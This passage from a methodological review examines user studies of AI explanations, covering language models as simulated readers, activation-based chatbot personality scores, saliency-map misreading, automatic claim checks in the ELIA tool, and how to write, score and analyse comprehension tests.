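### A language model as the reader

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini instead of human participants to predict the answers of three weaker open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of the 1,204 items consisted of two questions about the same short passage. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and predicted that model's answer to the second. Hong and Roth call this a counterfactual test, although the second question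 is a new one and not a small alteration of the first.

Some of the explanations were attributions, which identify the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer, as an attribution heatmap does, but in words. The others were rationales that the model wrote, either by reasoning step by step before it answered or by justifying its answer afterwards. Hong and Roth repeated the test for one of the three models, Llama-3-8B, with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that the reader predicted exactly.

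| Explanation of the first answer | GPT-5-mini as reader | DeepSeek-R1 as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Justification written afterwards | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Attributed evidence, reworded by an AI | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both language-model readers most, but the gain from the most influential sentence was about 17 points for one and 4 for the other. Even with the step-by-step reasoning, the two readers made exactly the same prediction for only 53% of the items. If two language models differ this much, neither is a safe substitute for a person. Hong and Roth consider it an open question how closely such results match what people would do.

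Much of the gain probably comes from help with the second question rather than from insight into the model. To test this, Hong and Roth gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B added 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama's answers and 18.2 on average when it was predicting those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted. The comparison is rough because some models may be easier to predict than others, but Hong and Roth also conclude that information about the task accounts for most of the benefit.

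In one of their successful examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reader learns from the reasoning it is given that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so it correctly predicts that the model will decline to answer. The reader didn't need to know anything about the model's habits, because the explanation had already addressed the question.

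The set-up may have another problem. According to the paper, the reader sees the passage, but the prompts in the appendix leave it out. If the reader didn't have the passage, a sentence quoted from it would supply facts needed for the second question. This would help explain why a full sentence was so useful, while an AI-written rewording, which tended to keep only what mattered for the first answer, was not. It can't be the whole explanation, since sentences picked at random added only 4.5 points.

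Researchers could also use the swapped explanation in studies with people. One group would see explanations of the model they are predicting, and another equally good explanations of a different model's answers to the same questions. If both groups improved equally, participants would have learned about the questions rather than the model.

### Scoring a chatbot's personality

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed people a reading of a language model's activations as they designed a chatbot. Many services let users create a chatbot by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Users can't be sure what personality will result. For example, a request to be supportive may produce a chatbot that agrees with everything. The study's interface scores 16 traits in eight opposing pairs, such as empathetic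 and unempathetic or honest and sycophantic, before the user starts chatting.

The scores for empathy show how this works. Another AI model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment, as well as 40 situations to respond to. Karny and colleagues ran all the combinations through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They kept the replies that a third AI model judged to show the intended trait, then averaged the activations within each group of replies. Subtracting the unempathetic average from the empathetic one gives a list of numbers b, which points in the direction of empathy. If a is the activation at the last token of a user's system prompt, the score is

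s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score measures how far the prompt's activation extends in the direction of empathy. The team rescaled the scores so that 1 and −1 correspond to the most extreme prompts they generated. The user sees the result as a circular chart, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

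The study included 80 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each person designed a chatbot to give emotional support, then talked to it for up to ten minutes and could revise the prompt at any time. A randomly chosen 42 people saw the chart before they started chatting, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

Before either group saw the chart or the definitions, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. The 16th, toxicity, never appeared in the scores. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic and serious, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues present this as evidence that people need such a tool. But both groups made these predictions before the chart appeared, so the predictions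 can't be used to tell whether the chart helps.

The study did not compare prediction accuracy between the arms, because participants didn't predict the traits again after seeing the chart. They only rated how well they could predict unintended behaviour, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the arms (p = 0.53, or 0.44 for negative behaviour specifically).

A bigger problem is that the study judged participants' answers against the tool's own scores rather than against what their chatbot did. The researchers had checked the scores on prompts that asked for a trait at five strengths. The scores followed the requested strength closely for traits such as empathy and formality, moderately for sycophancy, and poorly for hallucination (the tendency to make things up), where the requested strength explained only 34% of the variation in scores. This check shows that the tool can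 detect what a prompt asks for, but not that the chatbot will comply, which is what users want to know.

Much of the disagreement may also arise because participants and the tool used different scales. Participants who expected high empathy tended to have prompts with high empathy scores (a correlation of 0.68), and the correlations were positive for all 15 traits. People had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait, but disagreed with the tool about how much. A participant's 8 out of 10 has no obvious equivalent among the tool's scores. Karny and colleagues also found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a wordy prompt could make its author look overoptimistic. And since each pair of traits had a single rating, someone who expected too much humour also expected too little seriousness, which counted as two errors.

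The study could have collected better evidence. The platform saved every conversation, so people who didn't know the scores could have rated how empathetic or sycophantic each chatbot's replies were. These ratings would have shown whether the participant or the tool was more accurate. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that honesty scored low, and then received false information from the chatbot. This is only one case, but it makes the right kind of comparison, between the chart's score and the chatbot's behaviour. A full prediction test would show the chart to one of two groups, ask both groups how the chatbot will respond to specific messages, and compare their predictions with its replies.

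### More trust, no more revision

After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other arm (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but this is doubtful. The chart group was somewhat more trusting before the chat, though not significantly so, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the arms (p = 0.44). The comparison after the chat was also the only one of several to reach significance. Even if the chart did raise trust, that would be good only if the chatbots deserved it, which the study didn't measure.

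The chart did not noticeably change how people revised their designs. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with it and 1.58 without it, and their final chatbots had similar scores. With 80 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small effect. People also had little reason to revise, because both groups were highly satisfied with their chatbots, and many never changed their first prompt. Karny and colleagues suggest testing the chart on harder tasks, in which people must avoid a particular trait or repair a faulty chatbot. People still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

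Pataranutaporn, Baez and Karny list the study on the project's web page as accepted for the 2026 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces. The abstract on that page reports the same findings, including the increase in trust.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, an earlier interface that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their gender, with a confidence percentage for each inference. Users can correct an inference, for example by setting their gender to "male", and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. Karny and colleagues report that the dashboard improved transparency and user experience, but neither improvement shows that people could predict the chatbot better.

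TalkTuner would suit a prediction test well. Users can see whether the chatbot has inferred their gender correctly, but not whether that inference affects its answers. Before users change the gender setting, a researcher could ask them to predict how the answer will change, then compare their prediction with the new answer.

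## Do people understand the model or only the display?

Someone who has studied a display carefully can still be wrong about the model in three ways. In one heatmap for the Colosseum prompt, "Colosseum" is dark and "city" is pale, meaning that "Colosseum" had more influence on the answer "Rome". Anna misreads the display and thinks "city" mattered most, because it would have mattered most to her. Ben reads the colours correctly, then concludes that the model would also give the right city for the Eiffel Tower. He may be right, but the heatmap covers only one answer to one prompt, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Carla also reads the colours correctly and concludes only that "Colosseum" had more influence than "city". But this model answers "Rome" whatever landmark the prompt names, so the heatmap is wrong. It lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the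 model computed.

A quiz might ask which word the heatmap shows as most influential. Anna would get this wrong. Ben and Carla would answer correctly, but so would many people who know nothing true about the model.

### Misread highlights

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) isolated misreading by leaving out the model. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews and gave every word a random shade of red. For each sentence, participants rated how important one of its words had been "to the model" on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades did not represent a real model's behaviour, so if ratings depended on anything besides the colours, the cause had to be how people read the display.

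Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words make bigger patches of red. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, which suggests that people confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Ratings also rose gradually during the experiment.

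The effect of word length appeared again among 25 German speakers who saw sentences from a supposed fact-checking system, and among 60 people who saw shading from a real sentiment model. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect.

There is no correct rating for a given shade of red, so these experiments can't measure how many people misread the highlights. They show only that irrelevant properties of the words shifted people's readings. Some of the shifts are also defensible. For example, people gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and a word may well matter less when ten others also contribute to the model's output.

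In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) report a later experiment in which the highlighting of neighbouring words also distorted how important a word seemed. Left and right neighbours had different effects. They question whether heatmaps should keep showing importance word by word. The problem may be worse for language models, whose heatmaps colour tokens, because a reader who wants to know how much "Colosseum" mattered has to combine the colours of its four tokens.

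### Experts and rearranged charts

Data scientists also misread displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used either InterpretML or SHAP, two popular tools that chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to the predictions. The researchers had built in six common problems. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

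Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four remarked on the spike. One participant who saw it wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person read the chart correctly but mistook a flaw in the data for a fact about income.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. When asked what the score axis meant on charts of a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately and more than half did not understand it at all. The researchers also showed about half the participants, chosen at random, charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

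The false charts made no significant difference to participants' accuracy on four multiple-choice questions. One asked, for instance, which input was the third most important "according to the explanation system". A quiz like this can't detect a false chart, because anyone who reads the chart correctly gets the point.

Participants were also about as confident that the false explanations were reasonable as they were about the real ones. With roughly 100 people in each half, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so a large drop in confidence is unlikely. Participants shown the false explanations were less confident in the model, however. They seem to have noticed a problem and blamed the model, although the researchers had tampered only with the charts. The mistake is understandable because a strange model can also produce strange charts,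 and participants saw only fixed pictures. Still, about two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use, with no clear difference between the halves. In an exploratory analysis, Kaur and colleagues found that people with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy it.

### Questions a display cannot answer

These earlier studies mainly documented the problems, while *Explanation Navigator* tested a remedy for overreaching. It studied credit decisions rather than the internals of language models. A small neural network scored applicants for a higher credit limit using six factors, such as how many loans they had held.

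The team first interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) charts showed how an applicant's score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same. Participants read the curves correctly, but all nine also used them to rank the factors by importance to the current score, for instance by picking the steepest curve. A steep curve means that changing the factor would change the score a lot, but it doesn't show how much the factor contributed to the applicant's current score.

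Showing participants other charts that did contain the answer did not reliably correct their mistakes. Some participants took agreement between two charts as proof that they had read the first one properly. Others ignored the charts that didn't fit their reading.

In the online experiment that followed, 316 people saw either ICE charts or importance charts, which show how much each factor raised or lowered the current score. For each kind of chart, one group had only a brief note on what the chart shows. A second group could question a chatbot, which explained when and why the chart couldn't answer their question. For the third group, the chatbot also supplied a different chart that could. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 people.

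Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using the chatbot. Each question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Help before the test | Importance chart: answerable questions | Importance chart: unanswerable questions | ICE chart: unanswerable questions |
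|---|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a suitable chart | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people did reasonably well on questions the importance chart could answer and badly on questions it couldn't. A test with only answerable questions would have missed most of the problem. The full chatbot raised scores on the unanswerable questions by 37.0 percentage points for the importance chart and 44.2 for the ICE chart (p < 0.001 for both). Scores on the answerable questions also rose, by about 13 points for both charts, so people hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

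(The paper's combined scores for all ten questions don't quite fit these figures. For the importance chart with a brief note, 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on six should average 44.3%, but the paper gives 49.3%.)

What the chatbot told people probably accounts for only part of the gain over the brief note. Everyone knew that the test would ask whether the chart gave enough information, but only the chatbot groups were told to explore the chart's scope and limitations. Their instructions suggested questions close to those on the test, such as whether the chart shows which factors matter most for all applicants. These groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study.

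The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. Supplying a suitable chart added 16.0 points for the importance chart and 26.3 for the ICE chart. However, every group that received the suitable chart was also told the limits of the original one, so we don't know how much stating those limits contributes once people have a chart that answers their question. The team left out the suitable chart without the limits because that condition had failed in the nine interviews, which are weak evidence for the decision.

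Participants' scores on the unanswerable questions more than doubled with the full chatbot, but their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly between the conditions. People also often want information that a display can't show. By the team's count, which relied on an AI model to sort the questions, 77.5% of what participants asked the chatbots went beyond the chart.

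A similar chatbot might help users of a logit lens, who could see "Paris" in a cell and ask whether the model relied on it. It would be harder to build, though, because the credit chatbot drew on a written description of what each chart can and can't establish. Researchers would need an equally reliable description for displays of model internals, and Joshi and colleagues found that researchers often overstate what their own patching results show.

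### What ELIA's checks verify

Careful reading and restraint don't help when the explanation itself is wrong. This is a particular risk with ELIA, because an AI model writes its explanations. Eidt and Feldhus therefore built in automatic checks. After writing an explanation, the AI model lists the factual claims in it. Software compares numerical claims, such as which layer had the highest activation, with the data behind the display. The same AI model judges whether more abstract claims, such as that early layers handle syntax, are plausible given the data. Users can see the result for each claim.

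The share of verified claims ranged from 86.8% to 100%, depending on the type of explanation. Adding up the paper's counts gives 181 of 204 claims about attribution heatmaps (89%), 150 of 155 about function vectors (97%) and 297 of 308 about circuits (96%). Students found the heatmap the hardest display to use, so they may have relied most on the text where it was least accurate.

Using the same AI model to write explanations and judge them is risky because it may repeat its own mistakes. If it wrongly treats strong activation as confidence, it can make that error in the explanation and then approve it. The model also chooses which claims to list for checking, so any false statement it leaves out goes unchecked. To reduce this risk, Eidt and Feldhus compare claims directly with the data where they can, constrain the judge with fixed rules, and use settings that make its verdicts repeatable.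 They conclude that this effectively prevents the model from confirming claims it made up, but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. They do not report how many of the 667 claims the AI model judged, or how often people agreed with its verdicts.

ELIA can mark a claim as verified after checking only part of it. In one example from the paper's appendix, an explanation for a prompt about the capital of France said that the word "of" linked "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model correctly answered "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because "of" had an average influence score of 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but not that it linked the two words or ensured the correct answer.

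In the other example, the check also passed an explanation that went beyond the evidence. The AI model explaining a circuit graph took high activations in the late layers as a sign that the model being explained was confident in its output. The AI judge approved this on the general principle that late layers combine information to finalise the output, which has little to do with confidence. ELIA could have used the probability that the model gave to its answer, which is a much more direct measure.

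Even a perfect check of this kind would only compare the text with the analysis, which may misrepresent the model. ELIA's three heatmap methods can rank the words of a prompt differently. An accurate description of each heatmap would pass the check, even though the rankings can't all be right about which word mattered most. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which some heatmaps looked much the same whether or not the model had learned anything. An accurate description of such a heatmap would reveal nothing about what the model had learned.

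The AI-written labels in the circuit graph have a similar weakness. When an explanation mentions a feature for "country names", ELIA compares the phrase with the label, so the claim passes even if the label is wrong.

Researchers could test the checks by planting false claims in the explanations and counting how many the checks miss. They should include both claims that contradict the data and claims that go beyond it, since ELIA seems more likely to miss the second kind. It would also help to have people judge a sample of the claims. Using a different AI model as the judge would cost less, but it would be useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

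### Testing for all three failures

A study of the Colosseum heatmap could test for misreading, overreaching and unfaithful displays in the same session. The researchers would first need to know which heatmaps are accurate. They could replace each word of the prompt with several alternatives and see which replacements change the model's answer. This test is imperfect because an odd replacement can itself disrupt the answer, but it would show that highlighting "Colosseum" is inaccurate if the model answers "Rome" for every landmark.

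Participants would then see some accurate heatmaps and some that are wrong or uninformative, without knowing which are which. Researchers can make a wrong heatmap by rearranging the labels, as Kaur and colleagues did, or by using a heatmap from another prompt. They can make an uninformative one with random colours, as Schuff and colleagues did. The table shows one question for each failure.

| Failure | Question | Right answer |
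|---|---|---|
| Misreading | According to the heatmap, which word influenced the answer most? | The darkest word |
| Overreaching | Does the heatmap establish that the model will name the right city for other landmarks? | No |
| Unfaithful display | Try some changes to the prompt. Is the heatmap accurate? | Depends on which heatmap the participant saw |

The last question is fair only if participants can experiment on the model. Participants who see only a heatmap can judge only whether it looks sensible, and a sensible heatmap may be false. The researchers should therefore include accurate heatmaps that look odd, perhaps because a full stop mattered a great deal, and false ones that look natural. Participants who judge by appearance will get both kinds wrong, while those who test the model may get them right. An interface like PatchLens would also be useful here, since letting people intervene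 in the model should make it easier to catch a misleading display.

The scores need to count both accepting false heatmaps and rejecting accurate ones as mistakes. Someone who rejects every heatmap will catch all the false ones but learn nothing from the accurate ones. Suppose participants accept 80% of the accurate heatmaps and 70% of the false ones. They are accepting most heatmaps of both kinds, so the 10-point difference measures their judgement better than the 80% does.

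False displays can also help researchers interpret ratings. Karny and colleagues could have given some people a personality chart with the trait names shuffled. If trust in the chatbot had risen just as much, the chart's accuracy could not have been the reason. Comparing real and false displays would also help researchers interpret the self-ratings in the PatchLens study, much as the inaccurate highlights did in Baer and colleagues' chart experiment.

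Deliberately false explanations may leave people with false beliefs about a model they go on using. Researchers should warn all participants at the start that some displays may be wrong, and tell them at the end which ones were wrong. The warning should use the same words in every arm, because it makes people more suspicious.

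## How should comprehension be tested and scored?

Lincroft and colleagues published all 13 questions from the PatchLens study with the answer key, so other researchers can learn from the test and its mistakes.

### Writing the questions

A test starts from learning objectives, which are statements of what a participant should be able to do after using the tool. Each objective should be specific enough for two people to agree on whether an answer meets it. "Explain why the activation at 'um' cannot depend on the word 'city'" is specific enough, while "Understand attention" is too vague.

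Each objective needs several questions, preferably three or four with different wording and examples. With only one question, a researcher can't tell whether people failed to understand the idea or misread the question. Six of the nine PatchLens objectives had a single question, which is one reason Lincroft and colleagues did not test for differences on individual objectives.

Wrong answer options work best when they reflect what people really believe. Researchers can ask open questions of a few dozen people like the intended participants, then turn the most common mistakes into answer options. Absurd options make a question too easy. In the fairness test by Zhao and colleagues, one option is that an algorithm for rating delivery drivers ensures "an absolutely fair assessment", and another is that human supervision is unnecessary. Most people can reject both without knowing anything about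 AI, which may help explain why people who had read no tutorial scored 0.75.

A pilot shows which questions are too easy, too hard or confusing. For each question, the researcher calculates the share of people who got it right and checks whether those people also did better on the rest of the test. *Psychometrics for physicians* (Tavakol and O'Brien, 2022) calls this item analysis and describes how to use it to find questions that don't separate strong candidates from weak ones. Item analysis also helps researchers avoid a ceiling effect like ELIA's. If 60% of people in a 30-person pilot get a question right, that figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a pilot of that size will reveal only extreme problems. Researchers should also replace any wrong option that nobody chooses.

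Before the main study, a few experts should answer the questions without seeing the key. In one PatchLens question, participants choose the reason models have a maximum context length (a limit on how much text they can take in). The answer marked correct is that each extra token needs more memory and calculation. One answer marked wrong is that longer inputs make the model produce off-topic and repetitive text. But models often write badly when the input is much longer than those they were trained on, so an expert might reasonably choose that answer.

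The software should shuffle the questions and the answer options for each participant. The PatchLens survey did this and required an answer to every question. It also didn't let people go back, so they couldn't use a later question to correct an earlier answer.

### What a wrong answer reveals

In one PatchLens question, a language model writes, "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin." The question asks how "99% sure" relates to the chance that the statement is correct. The table paraphrases the four answer options.

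| Option | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| A separate step calculated this probability before the model wrote anything | The person thinks the model measures its own certainty and reports it |
| The model predicted "99%" as text, like the rest of the sentence (correct) | The person can separate what a model writes from what is likely to be true |
| The number is the model's average accuracy on geography questions | The person thinks the number is a track record |
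| The model checked its training data, and 99% of the sources agreed | The person thinks the model looks facts up |

Someone who chooses the last option once may be guessing. Several other questions also have wrong options about looking things up, and someone who keeps choosing them probably has a misconception. Lincroft and colleagues report accuracy for each objective, but counts of each wrong answer would be more useful to a designer because they would show what the tutorial needs to correct.

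Participants could answer this question by elimination, without knowing how a model produces text. Nearly everyone knows that the Eiffel Tower is not in Berlin, the three wrong options all treat the 99% as a sound measurement, and only the correct option mentions the "wrong fact". These clues can't have helped everyone, because this objective was among the three on which PatchLens users scored lowest. Still, a better question would use a claim that participants can't check for themselves, such as the height of an obscure mountain.

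### A word that only one group had learned

In question K7, the one that accounted for a quarter of the gap between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer, a user wants a chatbot to classify film reviews and includes three labelled examples in the prompt. The question asks what changes inside the model. The right answer is that the examples become part of the input and the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) stay the same. Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights", while the PatchLens tutorial teaches the same idea through examples and never mentions it. A PatchLens user could understand the idea perfectly and still not recognise the right answer. (Lincroft and colleagues say that all four options refer to weights, but in the printed version only three do.)

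Without K7, Transformer Explainer's lead over PatchLens falls from 1.22 questions out of 13 to 0.91 out of 12. The PatchLens group's share of correct answers was so about 31 percentage points lower on K7, compared with an average of about 8 points lower on the other 12 questions. The unfamiliar word in K7 is a likely reason, but Transformer Explainer may also have taught the idea better. Giving half of each group a version of K7 that says "the model itself stays the same" would help separate the two explanations.

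Lincroft and colleagues noticed the problem only when they reviewed the questions after the study. They kept K7 in the main analysis and also reported the result without it as a check. This was the right choice, because researchers who drop questions after seeing the data can easily drop the ones that hurt their own tool. It would have been better to check before the study that, for every technical term in the test, either both tools teach it or the question defines it.

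### Correcting for lucky guesses

With four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about a quarter of the answers right. The usual correction is

corrected score = R − W/(n − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and n the number of options. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest blindly. A share (1 − k)/n of the answers will then be lucky guesses, and a share (1 − k)(n − 1)/n will be wrong. Dividing the wrong answers by n − 1 gives exactly the expected number of lucky guesses, and subtracting these leaves k. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the formula to 1924 and list 20 other ways to score such questions.

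The correction lowers PatchLens's average from 7.44 to 5.59 and Transformer Explainer's from 8.66 to 7.21. The gap between them grows by a third, from 1.22 to 1.63, but its standard error grows by the same proportion, so the p-value stays at about 0.12. This happens because, when everyone answers every question, the correction increases all differences between scores by the same proportion. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in simulated exams. Once the pass marks were adjusted, exactly the same people passed with corrected scores as with uncorrected ones.

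The correction also assumes that every wrong answer is a blind guess. A person who believes that chatbots look facts up will choose the matching option deliberately, and the formula will then deduct points for lucky guesses the person never made. This will be common in a test whose wrong options come from real misconceptions. It is simpler to report the uncorrected scores alongside the score expected from guessing.

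Allowing people to skip questions creates a different problem, because cautious people will leave blanks where bolder ones guess. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* points out that if everyone answers every question, counting right answers rewards partial knowledge and keeps willingness to take risks from affecting the score.

### What one person's score can support

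For questions marked right or wrong, researchers often estimate reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people) with a formula called KR-20:

reliability = (m/(m − 1)) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/s²)

Here m is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of people who got question i right, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, s² would equal the sum of the questions' variances, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and reliability would be zero. When people who get one question right also tend to get others right, the totals spread out more and reliability rises. The published PatchLens results imply that s² was about 9.6 and the sum about 2.9, which gives the reported reliability of 0.756. *Postexamination item analysis of undergraduate pediatric multiple-choice questions exam* calls values in this range (0.7 to 0.9)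 good, though *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions* recommends at least 0.8 for high-stakes exams.

Reliability leads to the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the chance error in one person's score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The PatchLens scores had a standard deviation (SD) of about 3.1 questions, so the standard error of measurement is 3.1 × √0.244, or 1.53 questions. A 95% interval for one person extends about three questions (1.96 × 1.53) in each direction, so someone who scores 8 out of 13 might have a true score anywhere from 5 to 11. This person almost certainly did better than guessing, but may have understood less than half of the material or most of it. Two people's scores must differ by at least five questions before we can be confident that one understood more than the other.

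These intervals are rough, especially near the ends of the scale. For a person who scores 12, the same calculation gives an interval of 9 to 15, even though the test has only 13 questions. Tavakol and O'Brien warn against relying on the standard error of measurement for extreme scores. KR-20 also comes from a single sitting, so it misses variation from one day to the next.

A short test is therefore a poor way to sort participants into those who understood and those who didn't. In simulations by Pink and colleagues, each question had five options, and the pass mark was the expected score of someone who knew half the answers. Someone who knew 40% of the answers passed a ten-question test 43% of the time. By a standard formula for test length, PatchLens would need about 38 questions of similar quality to reach a reliability of 0.9.

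Chance errors matter much less for group averages, because they partly cancel out. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the gap of 1.22 questions is only 0.80 of the standard error of measurement, but this compares a difference between two groups with the error in one person's score. For groups of 32 and 29, measurement error adds only about 0.4 questions to the uncertainty of the gap, and the gap's standard error of 0.78 already includes it. Even a perfectly reliable test would have reduced the gap's standard error only to about 0.68, so adding participants would have helped much more than lengthening the test.

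Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If the PatchLens participants' scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 2 questions but the same standard error of measurement, reliability would have been only about 0.41. Studies that admit only beginners may have low reliability for this reason. For such groups, *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* argues for judging an exam by its standard error of measurement.

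High reliability shows that a test's questions have something in common, but that may not be understanding. In at least four of the PatchLens questions, the right answer is a version of "the model generated this text by prediction and didn't look it up". A participant who has picked up that phrase could get them all right, which would raise both the score and the reliability.

### People and questions are both samples

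The 61 participants gave 793 answers, but these are not 793 independent pieces of evidence. A well-informed person will tend to get many questions right, and many people will get an easy question right. A mixed logistic model takes both into account:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = b0 + b1(tool) + person + question

P is the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. "Tool" is 1 for PatchLens and 0 for Transformer Explainer. The "person" term is higher for people who know more, and the "question" term is higher for easier questions. The model treats both sets of terms as random draws from larger populations, because researchers want to learn about beginners' understanding in general, beyond these 61 people and 13 questions.

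Lincroft and colleagues estimated an odds ratio (e raised to the power b1) of 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.16. At that ratio, a person with a two-in-three chance of answering a question correctly after using Transformer Explainer would have about a 54% chance after using PatchLens. Cho and colleagues used a similar model for their quiz, with a random term for people but none for questions, so their result applies more clearly to the quiz's seven questions than to others they might have asked.

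Lincroft and colleagues' claim that their model generalises beyond the 13 questions is only partly true. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out anyway. The greater risk is that a tool helps more with some questions than with others, as the result for K7 suggests. The equation doesn't allow for this, because it gives b1, the tool's effect, the same value for every question. Researchers can add a term that lets this effect vary between questions, but 13 questions are too few to estimate it well.

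### Testing before as well as after

A test taken only after use, like the one in the PatchLens study, can't show how much anyone learned. Giving the same test before and after people use the tool measures change, but they may remember the questions and search the tool for the answers. A comparison group that uses a different tool only partly solves this, since one tool may be easier to search than the other.

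Parallel forms are two versions of a test with different questions on the same objectives. They should match in difficulty and format but rarely match perfectly, so half of each arm should take form A first and the other half form B. Suppose the tool raises scores by 8 percentage points and form B is 10 points harder. People who take A and then B will seem to lose 2 points, while those who take B and then A will seem to gain 18. Averaging the two groups' changes gives the true gain of 8 points.

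Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the order of their two cases, but they had other data that could have helped to separate learning from difficulty. After the tutorials, participants also answered questions on the three topics they hadn't studied. According to the published schedule for the interactive groups, people who had studied diversity got the language-model case about the lawyer, while those who had studied fairness or worldviews got the one about scientific summaries. None of them had studied language models, and their topics had been assigned at random. Comparing their scores would have shown whether the lawyer case was harder, and so whether difficulty could explain the puzzling fall in language-model scores. But the paper reports only combined scores for the other topics.

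### Marking explanations

Multiple-choice questions test whether people can recognise a good explanation. Researchers can test whether people can produce one by asking them to write it and marking the answer with a rubric, a list of what earns points. For example, participants might drag the layer-20 cell at "Tower" onto "um" and then write what the result shows.

| One point for | Example |
|---|---|
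| Saying what changed | One activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt replaced another |
| Giving the comparison | Without the patch, the model answered "Rome" |
| Drawing the right conclusion | That activation was enough to change the answer to "Paris" |
| Stating a limit | The result covers only this location and this pair of prompts |

A participant might write, "I copied the Tower cell over and Rome turned into Paris, so the model stores Paris in layer 20." This answer earns the first two of the four points. Raters should also record the claim about storage as a misconception, because the score alone doesn't show it.

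Two raters should mark the answers independently, without knowing which arm each came from. Even with the labels removed, a word like "grid" or "slider" can reveal which tool the participant used. To check the blinding, researchers can ask the raters to guess the arm for each answer. If the raters are right much more than half the time, the marking was not blind.

Researchers should report how often the raters agreed before they discussed their differences, and adjust that figure for chance. If two raters each award a point to 90% of the answers, they will agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement of 85% would be 3 points better than chance, out of a possible 18. Low adjusted agreement usually means that the rubric needs clearer rules, so it is best to try the rubric on pilot answers first.

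Scoring written explanations with a rubric favours people who write well. Some people can also use a rule they can't describe, as may have happened in the chart experiment by Baer and colleagues. Written explanations therefore work best alongside multiple-choice questions and prediction tests.

### New prompts and later dates

In a transfer test, people apply what they learned to something they haven't seen. After practising on landmarks, participants could close the tool and read about a patch between two prompts on the birthplaces of Chopin and Beethoven that changes the answer from "Germany" to "Poland". They then choose what the patch establishes from several options. The wrong options could be that the model stores the birthplace only at that location, that it can't answer "Poland" without that activation, or that the same location will work for every composer. If the study compares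 the tool with one that doesn't teach patching, researchers should report these results separately from those of the shared test.

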